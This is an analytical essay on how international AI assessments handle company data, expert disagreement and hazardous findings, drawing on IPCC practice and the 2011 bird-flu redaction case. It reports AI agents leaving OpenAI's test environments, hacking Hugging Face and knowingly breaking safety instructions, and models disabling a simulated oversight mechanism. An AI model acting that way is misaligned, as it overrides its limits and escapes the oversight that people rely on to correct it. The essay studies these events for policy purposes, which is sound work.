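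OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, so researchers elsewhere can't repeat the tests. OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it chose them itself. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, on the day the reports came out, that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

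The panel doesn't list among its sources any company records that it obtained itself. It apparently had to rely on OpenAI's account for the events of May and most of June, and for the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. The IPCC's rules would require the panel to give reviewers copies of the underlying records, but it couldn't have done this for most of them.

### What the panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that greater capability can help AI systems with misaligned goals, which conflict with what people intended, to find loopholes and conceal what they do. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel was most concerned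 that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions.

METR read the agents' records directly, so the evidence for what they did is strong, but the evidence for why they did it is much weaker. To show that training caused the behaviour, an investigator would need the training data and earlier versions of the model, and METR's terms excluded the incidents during training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out beforehand that METR's review would answer a specific set of questions rather than search comprehensively for root causes. METR has since asked for root cause investigations into how such motives arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

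The panel's claim about training methods must therefore rest mostly on the wider research it cites. The claim may well be correct, and "can lead" is modest wording. But a reader of the press release could easily think the incident proved it.

### A failure of the model or of the company?

In October, three of the researchers who had criticised the panel in July argued that it had mistaken a corporate failure for a property of AI models. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the system had done "exactly what it was built to do". If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforces its norms, a harmful shortcut becomes the logical choice. On this view, the useful questions are who built and deployed the system and why they didn't secure it properly.

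They also objected to the panel's language. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind, but it also describes agents as "willingly" taking risks to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues think that the agents' written reasoning is only plausible text and is not evidence of their motives. They would rather governments relied on corporate liability, which doesn't require settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

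The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless with a model that also behaves in ways the company didn't intend. The panel acknowledged both problems. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. That counts against the idea that the agents had no rules to break, unless one rejects their written reasoning as evidence, as the critics more or less do.

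But the critics' case is stronger than they make explicit, because OpenAI gave outsiders far more material about its agents than about its managers. METR could study thousands of messages, but its remit did not cover how the company had run its own investigation or would prevent a repeat. Even a fair-minded assessor working from such material will naturally explain the incident by what the agents did. To weigh the company's share of responsibility, the panel would have needed security reviews, internal warnings and the names of those who approved the tests.

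Liability lawsuits might eventually produce some of this evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and the panel can't. As the brief points out, applying liability to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care, but a court can order documents that bear on those questions too.

### Routes to better data

**Agreements with government institutes.** In July, American regulators were negotiating for pre-release access to models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. Such agreements let skilled testers find problems before the public does. They can also include good technical protection. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure computing environment that protects both the developer's model and the tester's questions, though only with small models not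 in commercial use.

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement or agree to share less next time. An international panel also doesn't automatically see the results. The secretariat of the AI Safety Report is based in the UK institute, but if the institute has received data in confidence, it can't simply pass them to advisers from 29 countries. The UN panel is even less closely connected to the institute, and the United States opposes the panel.

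Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has more power than any of these institutes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can also appoint independent experts for an evaluation and request access, including to source code.

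By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Both had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. This will be an early test of whether the powers work, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

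Even if the Commission wins that argument, the panel may learn little, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission could still publish general findings, which would be more valuable to an assessment than a company's own account because the company would not have chosen the questions. But these findings would cover only companies that want to sell in Europe.

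**Mandatory incident reports.** The Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also keep independent databases of AI incidents. Incident reporting is probably the route that suits an international panel best. The September brief notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, and assessment bodies are good at combining reports from many places.

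A company can report only the incidents it notices, so a company that monitors its agents closely will look more dangerous in raw counts than one that barely monitors them. A panel would need to know how each company searches for incidents before comparing their numbers.

**Confidential submission.** Companies could give data to a panel on condition that it publishes only its conclusions. Suleyman and his fellow signatories had something like this in mind in 2023. Brundage and colleagues describe how other industries share confidential data. When one company considers buying another, for example, a "clean team" may read the confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors.

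The UN panel isn't ready for this. Several of its members work for AI companies, and no developer would want a competitor's employee to read its test results. The panel would need a small group of members without such ties, secure facilities and published rules, none of which it appears to have. Readers would also have to accept some findings on trust. The IPCC avoids this by keeping its sources open to reviewers, but for AI it may sometimes be better to have a finding that three named, independent experts have checked than no finding at all. (Some results also have to stay confidential because they are dangerous, which is a separate reason for secrecy.)

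A panel could reasonably start with incident reports, which require the least trust, and use confidential submissions from companies only for questions that no other source can answer.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

All these routes work least well for models that companies do not release. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

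If Axios is right, an assessment that relies on public models describes technology that its makers have already surpassed. Both AI assessments should therefore state whether a finding about "leading" systems covers only released ones. An outside audit wouldn't necessarily help, because auditors can rule out undisclosed training runs only at two levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, and neither level was feasible yet in January.

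The Axios report is also a news story based on what employees told journalists, so authors would have trouble citing it under the IPCC's rules on sources. But for now, a panel that wanted to tell governments about these models would have few other sources besides what the companies choose to disclose.

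## How should a report present experts who disagree?

Even if AI companies opened all their files, experts would draw different conclusions from them. An assessment must then report only what everyone accepts, quantify the uncertainty, or present both sides of the argument. The IPCC mostly quantifies the uncertainty, using a fixed vocabulary it calls calibrated language.

### The IPCC's two scales

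IPCC authors choose their words from two scales under the current rules, which Michael Mastrandrea, Christopher Field and colleagues set out in a 2010 guidance note.

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. To place a finding on it, the authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also judge the agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the least. No formula sets the level for the cases in between, so two teams could reasonably give the same finding different levels.

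The likelihood scale expresses probability, and its terms have numbers:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

(Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for at least 95 per cent.)

The 2021 volume, for example, estimated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range was 2.5 to 4°C and the very likely range was 2 to 5°C. The very likely range is wider because it had to be more certain to contain the true value.

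Authors should give a probability only when they have enough evidence for one. Giving a probability without a confidence level implies that their confidence is high or very high. Readers can easily mistake low confidence for low probability. When the IPCC warned with low confidence that the sea might rise by nearly 2 metres, it meant the science was too weak to say how probable this was.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes these terms as an honest way to reflect disagreement without forcing a consensus. I am less positive about the confidence scale, because it mixes two kinds of doubt. "Medium confidence" can mean that all the authors are half convinced, or that only half of them are convinced. A minister might want to respond differently in each case, but can tell which one applies only if the report also gives the authors' separate judgements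 of evidence and agreement.

### What readers make of "very likely"

The likelihood scale works only if readers know what its words mean. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) tested this on 223 volunteers, who read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also look at the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed in the sentence beside the word.

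The volunteers interpreted "very likely" as less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" as more probable. Having the table didn't solve the problem, but printing the numbers in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official meaning.

In a follow-up with a national sample of Americans, Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) found that people's interpretations also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Including the numbers improved understanding regardless of those views. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found much the same result. Laypeople read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC authors meant, and understood them better when the numbers were in the sentence.

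The volunteers in the experiments were not ministers or climate negotiators, who may know the scale better. But most officials who read an AI assessment will be laypeople on AI, and many will read it in a second language. Putting the number beside the term, as in "very likely (at least 90 per cent)", takes half a line. Yet the IPCC defined its terms in a footnote to the 2021 summary, which is close to the version that worked badly when tested.

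### What consensus left out in Antarctica

Calibrated language can describe only the findings that authors choose to include. *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 paper in *Science* by Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues, argued that seeking agreement tends to leave out unlikely but severe outcomes.

Oppenheimer and colleagues' main example was the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by more than 3 metres. Satellites had shown some glaciers speeding up, but the computer models of the time couldn't reproduce this. The IPCC's authors could agree on what the models calculated but not on how much the faster flow might add to sea level rise, so they left it out of their 2007 range of 18 to 59 centimetres. Oppenheimer and colleagues worried that policymakers would anchor on these numbers and give little thought to higher ones. They argued that by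 2007 governments needed a full account of the uncertainty, including the extremes, more than further assurance that scientists agreed about climate change.

The IPCC's 2007 summary did acknowledge that there was "no consensus" on the size of these effects. It also gave an example in which faster ice flow added 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range, and noted that larger values could not be excluded. But these caveats were in the text, and the numerical range was much easier to quote.

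The "least drama" hypothesis concerns scientists' professional caution, but the Antarctic problem doesn't depend on caution. Even incautious scientists would have it if they could publish only the numbers they all accepted.

One remedy is structured elicitation, in which researchers ask experts separately for their probabilities and combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) did this with 22 ice-sheet specialists. They asked them test questions with known answers, and gave more weight to those who had been accurate and realistic about their own uncertainty. Under high emissions, the resulting 90 per cent range for total sea-level rise by 2100 extended above 2 metres.

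The IPCC drew on that study in 2021. It gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise for very high emissions, and put the warning about 2 metres in a separate sentence. This solution came 14 years after the article in Science, but it seems a good one, because readers get both the range that most of the evidence supports and an outcome they might want to prepare for.

### How the AI Safety Report marks disagreement

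The UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report require it to state where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why" they do not. Explaining why experts disagree is more useful than noting where they do, and the editions have generally got better at explaining why.

The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) states that its contributors continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". It explains that experts often disagreed about the larger risks because they had different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and whether those efforts would work. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how governments would behave, which is a little awkward because the report was written for them.

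The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 repeated the phrase about minor and major questions. It also gave three views on how likely loss of control is over the next several years. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report said that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it could be so severe. It also reported a broad consensus that the AI of the day wasn't capable of escaping control in this way.

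The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 says its contributors "differ on some points", which is milder wording than before. But it explains the disagreement about loss of control better than the earlier editions. It traces the disagreement to three questions, which it discusses in turn: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. An official can then work out which of these questions divides two experts, and which of them a government could do something about.

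The report treats disagreement about jobs similarly. Some economists expect modest effects, while others expect large falls in wages and employment. The report attributes much of the gap to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

The report doesn't indicate how many experts are on each side. "Experts disagree" could describe an even split or one professor against the rest of the field. In the passage on loss of control, the 2026 edition cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. These counts only show which papers the writers chose to cite, not the ratio of experts who hold each view.

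### Did the UN panel smooth over its dissent?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". Its July 2026 report addresses disagreement among its own members in a disclaimer, which states that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral".

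Tucker and colleagues accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the value of a scientific panel is in showing those disagreements. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions, present competing views with the basis for each, and use calibrated language.

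The charge is too broad for the economic parts of the report. There the panel lists forecasts ranging from AI adding less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. It explains that the forecasts depend on assumptions about adoption and about how far machines can replace people. In its discussion of deepfakes in elections, the panel also notes that experts disagree about whether certain cases involved AI interference.

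The critics have a much better case on loss of control. The panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency, and that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. It does not define loss of control or mention that some experts consider the scenario implausible, although the 2026 AI Safety Report, which it cites, does mention their view.

The AI Safety Report and the UN panel's outline also differ in the futures they consider for the technology. The AI Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from progress stopping to AI that matches or exceeds people at cognitive work. The UN panel's outline covers the short, medium and long term, and ends with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration". It mentions that shortages of energy and data could slow progress, but includes no scenario in which progress stops.

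The panel seems to have documented disagreement well where the literature already presents it as ranges of numbers, and poorly where the members would have had to describe it themselves. Lack of time may explain some of the omissions, since the panel had about six weeks to write and agreeing on a sentence is quicker than describing a dispute fairly. But the economics section handled disagreement better and was written in the same time.

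### How far apart are the experts?

Surveys give a rough idea of what experts think, although the answers depend heavily on the questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting other events.

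These dates are surprisingly close together, but a median is only the middle answer, and two groups can have the same median even when their members' answers are decades apart. Other questions divide the groups more clearly. In a pilot study that the 2026 AI Safety Report cites, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

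The UN panel cites a large forecasting exercise on the American economy. The median forecast was that productivity would grow by about 1.2 per cent a year to 2030, or nearly 2 per cent if AI advanced rapidly. The most interesting result, which appears in a footnote, is that most of the disagreement was between people who had assumed the same AI progress. They were therefore mainly disagreeing about how the labour market would absorb the technology, and more evidence on AI capabilities wouldn't settle that.

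Experts disagree most about the worst outcomes. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk of an existential catastrophe for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

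### Four causes

Experts can be this far apart for several reasons, and a good report would separate them because they need different responses.

Some disagreements are about *evidence*. In one laboratory test, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. One expert may see this as an early sign of danger and another as the natural result of a contrived instruction. Better experiments could narrow their disagreement.

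Other disagreements are about definitions. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, but the answers are 69 years apart. Similarly, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's systems in 2026, but OpenAI regained control, so the incident doesn't meet the AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. Two experts could disagree about whether it was a loss of control simply because they define the term differently.

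Forecasts are harder to reconcile because nobody can check them yet. In the 2024 exercise, the worried group and the sceptics were much closer when they considered a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with median probabilities of 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing.

Finally, experts have different *values*. Two people who both put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent may still disagree about whether that justifies slowing down a useful technology, or about which side should have to prove its case. A scientific panel can't settle this and shouldn't try, but it can point out that the experts disagree about values rather than facts.

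Bommasani, who helped write both full editions of the AI Safety Report, argues that the field has ways to collect evidence but none to form a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to organise that work, with room for debate and without claiming that researchers can agree on everything. This could help with definitions, and perhaps with evidence. The 2024 exercise suggests that it would help less with forecasts and values. Eight weeks of discussion changed few minds, even though the participants mostly understood each other's arguments by the end.

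### One claim in four formats

An assessment could present the claim that AI agents will escape human control within ten years, and that this will be hard to reverse, in at least four ways. The sentences below are made up, except for the figures in the third.

| Format | Example | What it tells | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sentence | "No reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous agents." | What all the authors accept | Whether any of them expects an escape |
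| Calibrated sentence | "Agents may escape control within ten years (limited evidence, low agreement, low confidence)." | How weak the basis is | How probable the event is |
| Spread of estimates | "For an AI catastrophe by 2100, median estimates were 0.12 per cent among sceptics and 20 per cent among worried experts." | How far apart the experts are | Their reasons, and any mistake they share |
| Signed minority view | "Two members, named here, consider this implausible because monitoring would catch the agents first." | An argument, and who stands behind it | How many other experts agree |

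The consensus sentence is close to what the UN panel published. It is probably true, but it doesn't answer the question a minister would ask. A sceptic and a pessimist can both sign it, one because he thinks highly autonomous agents are a long way off and the other because she thinks they are nearly here.

The calibrated sentence is more candid, but the evidence is too limited for the authors to add a probability under the IPCC's rules. Readers would then have to guess the probability, and some would take "low confidence" to mean that the danger is small.

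Only the spread of experts' survey answers shows how much they disagree. But it looks more scientific than it is, and surveys rarely ask exactly what an assessment needs to know. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group of respondents, asked only about cases where people had failed to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, even though the second outcome is part of the first and so can't be more probable.

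The whole range of expert estimates can also be wrong. The AI Safety Report of February 2026 cited experts who gave an even chance that AI would score 75 per cent on undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030. By July the best score was already 88 per cent, on a set that includes harder problems. Weighting experts by their record, as Bamber and colleagues did, might have helped. But experts have no record of predicting loss of control, because there are no past cases, and skill at predicting test results may not carry over to it.

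The minority view gives the reader an argument to examine. In this example, a government could ask its own technical staff whether monitoring would catch the agents. Signing the view also makes experts careful. But some won't sign a view that might annoy an employer or funder, so a short list of names doesn't prove that few people agree.

I think a panel should start with the consensus sentence, then give the spread of answers, stating who answered and what they were asked. It should then briefly explain which of the four causes accounts for most of the gap. The UN panel could begin by polling its own 40 members anonymously and publishing the distribution. They are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and many of them specialise in other subjects, but the poll would show what "broad consensus" means in practice. Signed statements would be most useful in the chapters, for members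 who feel that the main text misrepresents the science.

### Does showing dissent invite delay?

People who oppose regulation have often used scientific doubt to delay it. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how opponents of climate policy later used the same methods. A lobbyist for an AI company could quote a paragraph on expert disagreement to argue that a law is premature.

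Experiments suggest that the format affects how readers respond. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a number with a range around it reduced people's trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it more. In a review of research, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) found that error ranges and probabilities generally did not harm audiences' responses to science, but that reports of scientists in conflict often did. These studies mostly measured trust and belief among the public, and officials may react differently. Still, the findings favour giving the range of experts' estimates over saying only that "experts disagree".

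Disagreement among experts can lead people to take precautions rather than wait. When Laure Cabantous and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price the same risks under different conditions, the insurers charged more when the probability was ambiguous than when experts agreed on a precise figure. For an insurer, doubt about the size of a danger is a reason to hold more money in reserve. A government could treat estimates ranging from 0.12 to 20 per cent in the same way, since the upper figure would justify a good deal of preparation even if it is probably too high.

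An assessment that is supposed to stay neutral on policy can't hide a disagreement to speed up a decision. Its authors would be making a policy choice for the reader, and outsiders would probably notice.

### Does it give fringe views equal weight?

A stronger objection is that giving opposing views equal attention can mislead readers about how divided experts are. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In about 53 per cent of them, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although scientists were nowhere near evenly divided.

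Printing the number of experts on each side only partly solves this. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on an expert panel took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made lopsided panels seem more evenly divided, even though participants could see the exact counts. A signed minority view next to a majority view of the same length would probably have the same effect, which is another reason to keep such statements out of the summary.

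Experts whose dissent is left out of a report can still publish it separately. In 2001 the British government set up a committee on the risks from radioactive material inside the body, and deliberately included critics of the official estimates. Two members could not accept the final report in 2004 and published a minority report. Readers of a separate report like this may never see the majority's response.

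A panel can set conditions for a minority statement. It could require dissenting members to cite research, keep the statement short, submit it to the same reviewers as the main text, and state how many members support it. These rules would keep out someone who merely dislikes the conclusion, without requiring the panel to decide in advance which views are respectable. That decision would be difficult in the field of AI because prominent researchers disagree. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton fear for humanity's survival, while LeCun has dismissed such fears as far-fetched.

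In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to AI causing outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave a lower chance. Neither group is a fringe, so a report would describe the field fairly by giving both views similar space. On narrower questions, such as whether AI can find flaws in real software, the evidence is now so strong that a dissenter should get a footnote at most.

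## What should an open international report leave out because it is dangerous?

Experts can debate a finding in public if everyone can read the evidence, but publishing the evidence for some findings about AI would put people at risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The types it lists range from film spoilers to military secrets, and only a few matter much to an AI assessment.

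A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* arises when proof that something can be done, even without details, may lead others to try it, as with the atomic bomb. An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points out a particularly harmful possibility, even if the facts are already public. An attacker has to find out which of the countless ways to do harm would work, and Bostrom warns that defenders who identify their own worst weaknesses also make that search easier.

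A scientific assessment does no new research, so it will seldom be the first to reveal a dangerous detail. The bigger worry is that it will draw attention to details already published. The experts read thousands of papers, pick out the few that matter and explain them in plain language, which would help a malicious reader almost as much as it would help a minister.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing rather than keep the information secret, because ignorance has its own dangers and people who notice a clumsy attempt to hide something learn that it is worth finding.

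### Why the IPCC rarely has this problem

A climate projection is little use as a weapon, because nobody can aim warming at a target. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight probably comes closest to an exception. Some scientists fear that discussing it will weaken efforts to cut emissions, but the IPCC has assessed it openly.

In biology, the danger of misuse limits the evidence on AI that reaches assessors. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that one AI model had outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Finding out whether such help would let a novice make a weapon would require a realistic trial, and running or publishing one might break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some test results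 are published with little detail, and others are not published. The report's uncertainty about biological risk therefore comes partly from caution, and more research of the same kind won't remove it.

The same report cites a study of AI tools for biology, in which 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so anyone could download them. Bengio and colleagues give these percentages without listing the tools, which seems about right, because a government learns that the problem is common and a malicious reader still has to look up the study.

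*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, counts some testing for dangerous abilities as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that even rivals could gain from working on it together. But it warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. If a report leaves out these methods, readers can't judge whether the testers were skilful or whether a better team would have found something worse.

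### The bird-flu papers

Scientists and officials seriously tried redaction in 2011, and it went badly. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects because health officials wanted to know whether the virus could start spreading from person to person.

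That October, couriers delivered the two manuscripts to a government advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with instructions to destroy them after review. The board had existed since 2005 and had never asked for a restriction on a paper. After more than five weeks of argument, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Arturo Casadevall, a member of the board, at first thought redaction was a "slippery slope", but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

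Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals, Nature and Science, had agreed in principle, provided the US government created a way to share the missing parts. The government couldn't work out how. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH, told the board in March 2012 that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick system of selective release.

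The American plan to redact the papers also met a diplomatic obstacle. In 2011, after years of debate, countries had agreed through the World Health Organization (WHO) to share flu virus samples and information about them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where the virus had hit poultry farmers hard, saw redaction as a way to keep the results from them. The board now had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

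The board's members had also heard new evidence. At a WHO meeting in February, the two scientists had explained that their altered viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets, which many people had not understood. Both then revised their papers. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, subject to further changes.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides of the split. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The minority concluded that one of the papers, the Fouchier manuscript, would directly enable misuse, and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to make much use of the data. The full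 papers came out in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

The board never decided that redaction was wrong in principle. Its majority and minority agreed on a "critical need" for a way to give sensitive results to people with a legitimate reason to see them. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, said afterwards that he and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access. Redaction failed mostly because nobody had built a system for controlled access before it was needed. An AI panel would have the same problem if it waited for its first dangerous finding before writing rules.

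The board also received the manuscripts late, a month after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. Even a redacted paper would have disclosed that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals. The board wanted this finding published, even if it was hazardous, because governments needed to know that a pandemic was possible.

It also matters who judges the danger. The NIH supported the board, had paid for the experiments and funded some of the board's members. One of those members, Michael Imperiale, said it had crossed his mind that voting against his funder would be awkward, but that he had followed his conscience.

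### When word gets out before the repair

Software flaws are easier to handle than viruses in one respect, because engineers can fix them. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the people who maintain the software and publishes the details once they have fixed it.

This arrangement depends on everyone keeping quiet until the fix is ready. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in software that a large share of websites use, and a rumour spreads while the maintainers are still working on the fix. Attackers then know there is a flaw to look for, and site owners can do little except limit access and wait.

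A rumour of this kind is an attention hazard, even though it contains hardly any data. Knowing that a large program had a serious flaw somewhere used to be of limited use, because finding the flaw took scarce skill. Now an attacker can use AI models to search the code. If an assessment body mentioned such a flaw in a brief before the fix was released, even in one vague sentence, it could do harm. It could discuss the flaw freely once most sites had installed the fix, and waiting until then would not make an annual report less useful.

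### What the two AI bodies do now

Neither AI body appears to have published a policy on dangerous findings. The UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report allow for official secrets, but they don't name anyone to decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish or require the report to disclose omissions.

In practice, open reports describe dangerous subjects only in general terms. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* said that key evidence on biological weapons, including some safety assessments of AI models, was confidential to prevent misuse. It added that policymakers would have to combine the report with classified research on threats. That is reasonable advice for the British or French government, but most governments do not have classified research of this kind.

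The 2026 edition comes fairly close in places to including information that should be left out. It has a diagram of the broad stages of making a biological weapon, marking where AI could help, and a sentence on how researchers have got round models' safety filters. The diagram comes from a study published in 2023 and gives no procedures, so the extra risk is probably small. It also shows officials where a safeguard might help. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone weighed the risk against the benefit before the diagram was included.

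The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave specific cybersecurity examples in its July 2026 report. It described a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in a video program, both found by an AI model. The panel seems to have taken these examples from material Anthropic published in April, so it disclosed nothing new. The panel wrote far less about biology.

### What the military exclusion removes

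The panel's ban on military topics extends to military chemical and biological misuse, and this shows in its findings. The main text on the subject is a short entry in a list of evidence gaps, under the heading of misuse by "non-State actors". There the panel says that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, and that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Elsewhere it refers to "novice private actors" and "private actors". The AI Safety Report, which has no such exclusion, gives biological and chemical risks seven pages.

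The exclusion is hard to apply to the science. If a test shows that a model can help with a difficult laboratory procedure, the result holds whether the user works for a terrorist group or a defence ministry. The panel can report the result but has to discuss it as if only terrorist groups could use it. A reader could conclude that states are not part of the problem, although states have the money, laboratories and trained staff that a novice lacks.

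The panel may lose less evidence through this exclusion than it seems. Bengio and colleagues note that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on how states use AI, so an open panel could not have obtained much of it. The exclusion also spares the panel some of its hardest decisions about what to publish. But the panel currently explains this limit in a section near the end, which few ministers will reach. Repeating it beside each finding on misuse would serve readers better.

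### When a company says a result is too dangerous to publish

Readers have more reason to distrust secrecy when the firm that calls a result dangerous may also find it embarrassing.

Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, observes that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose access to secrets is the main source of their power. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly warns that, among AI researchers, an exception for hazardous material could become "a cover for selective opacity".

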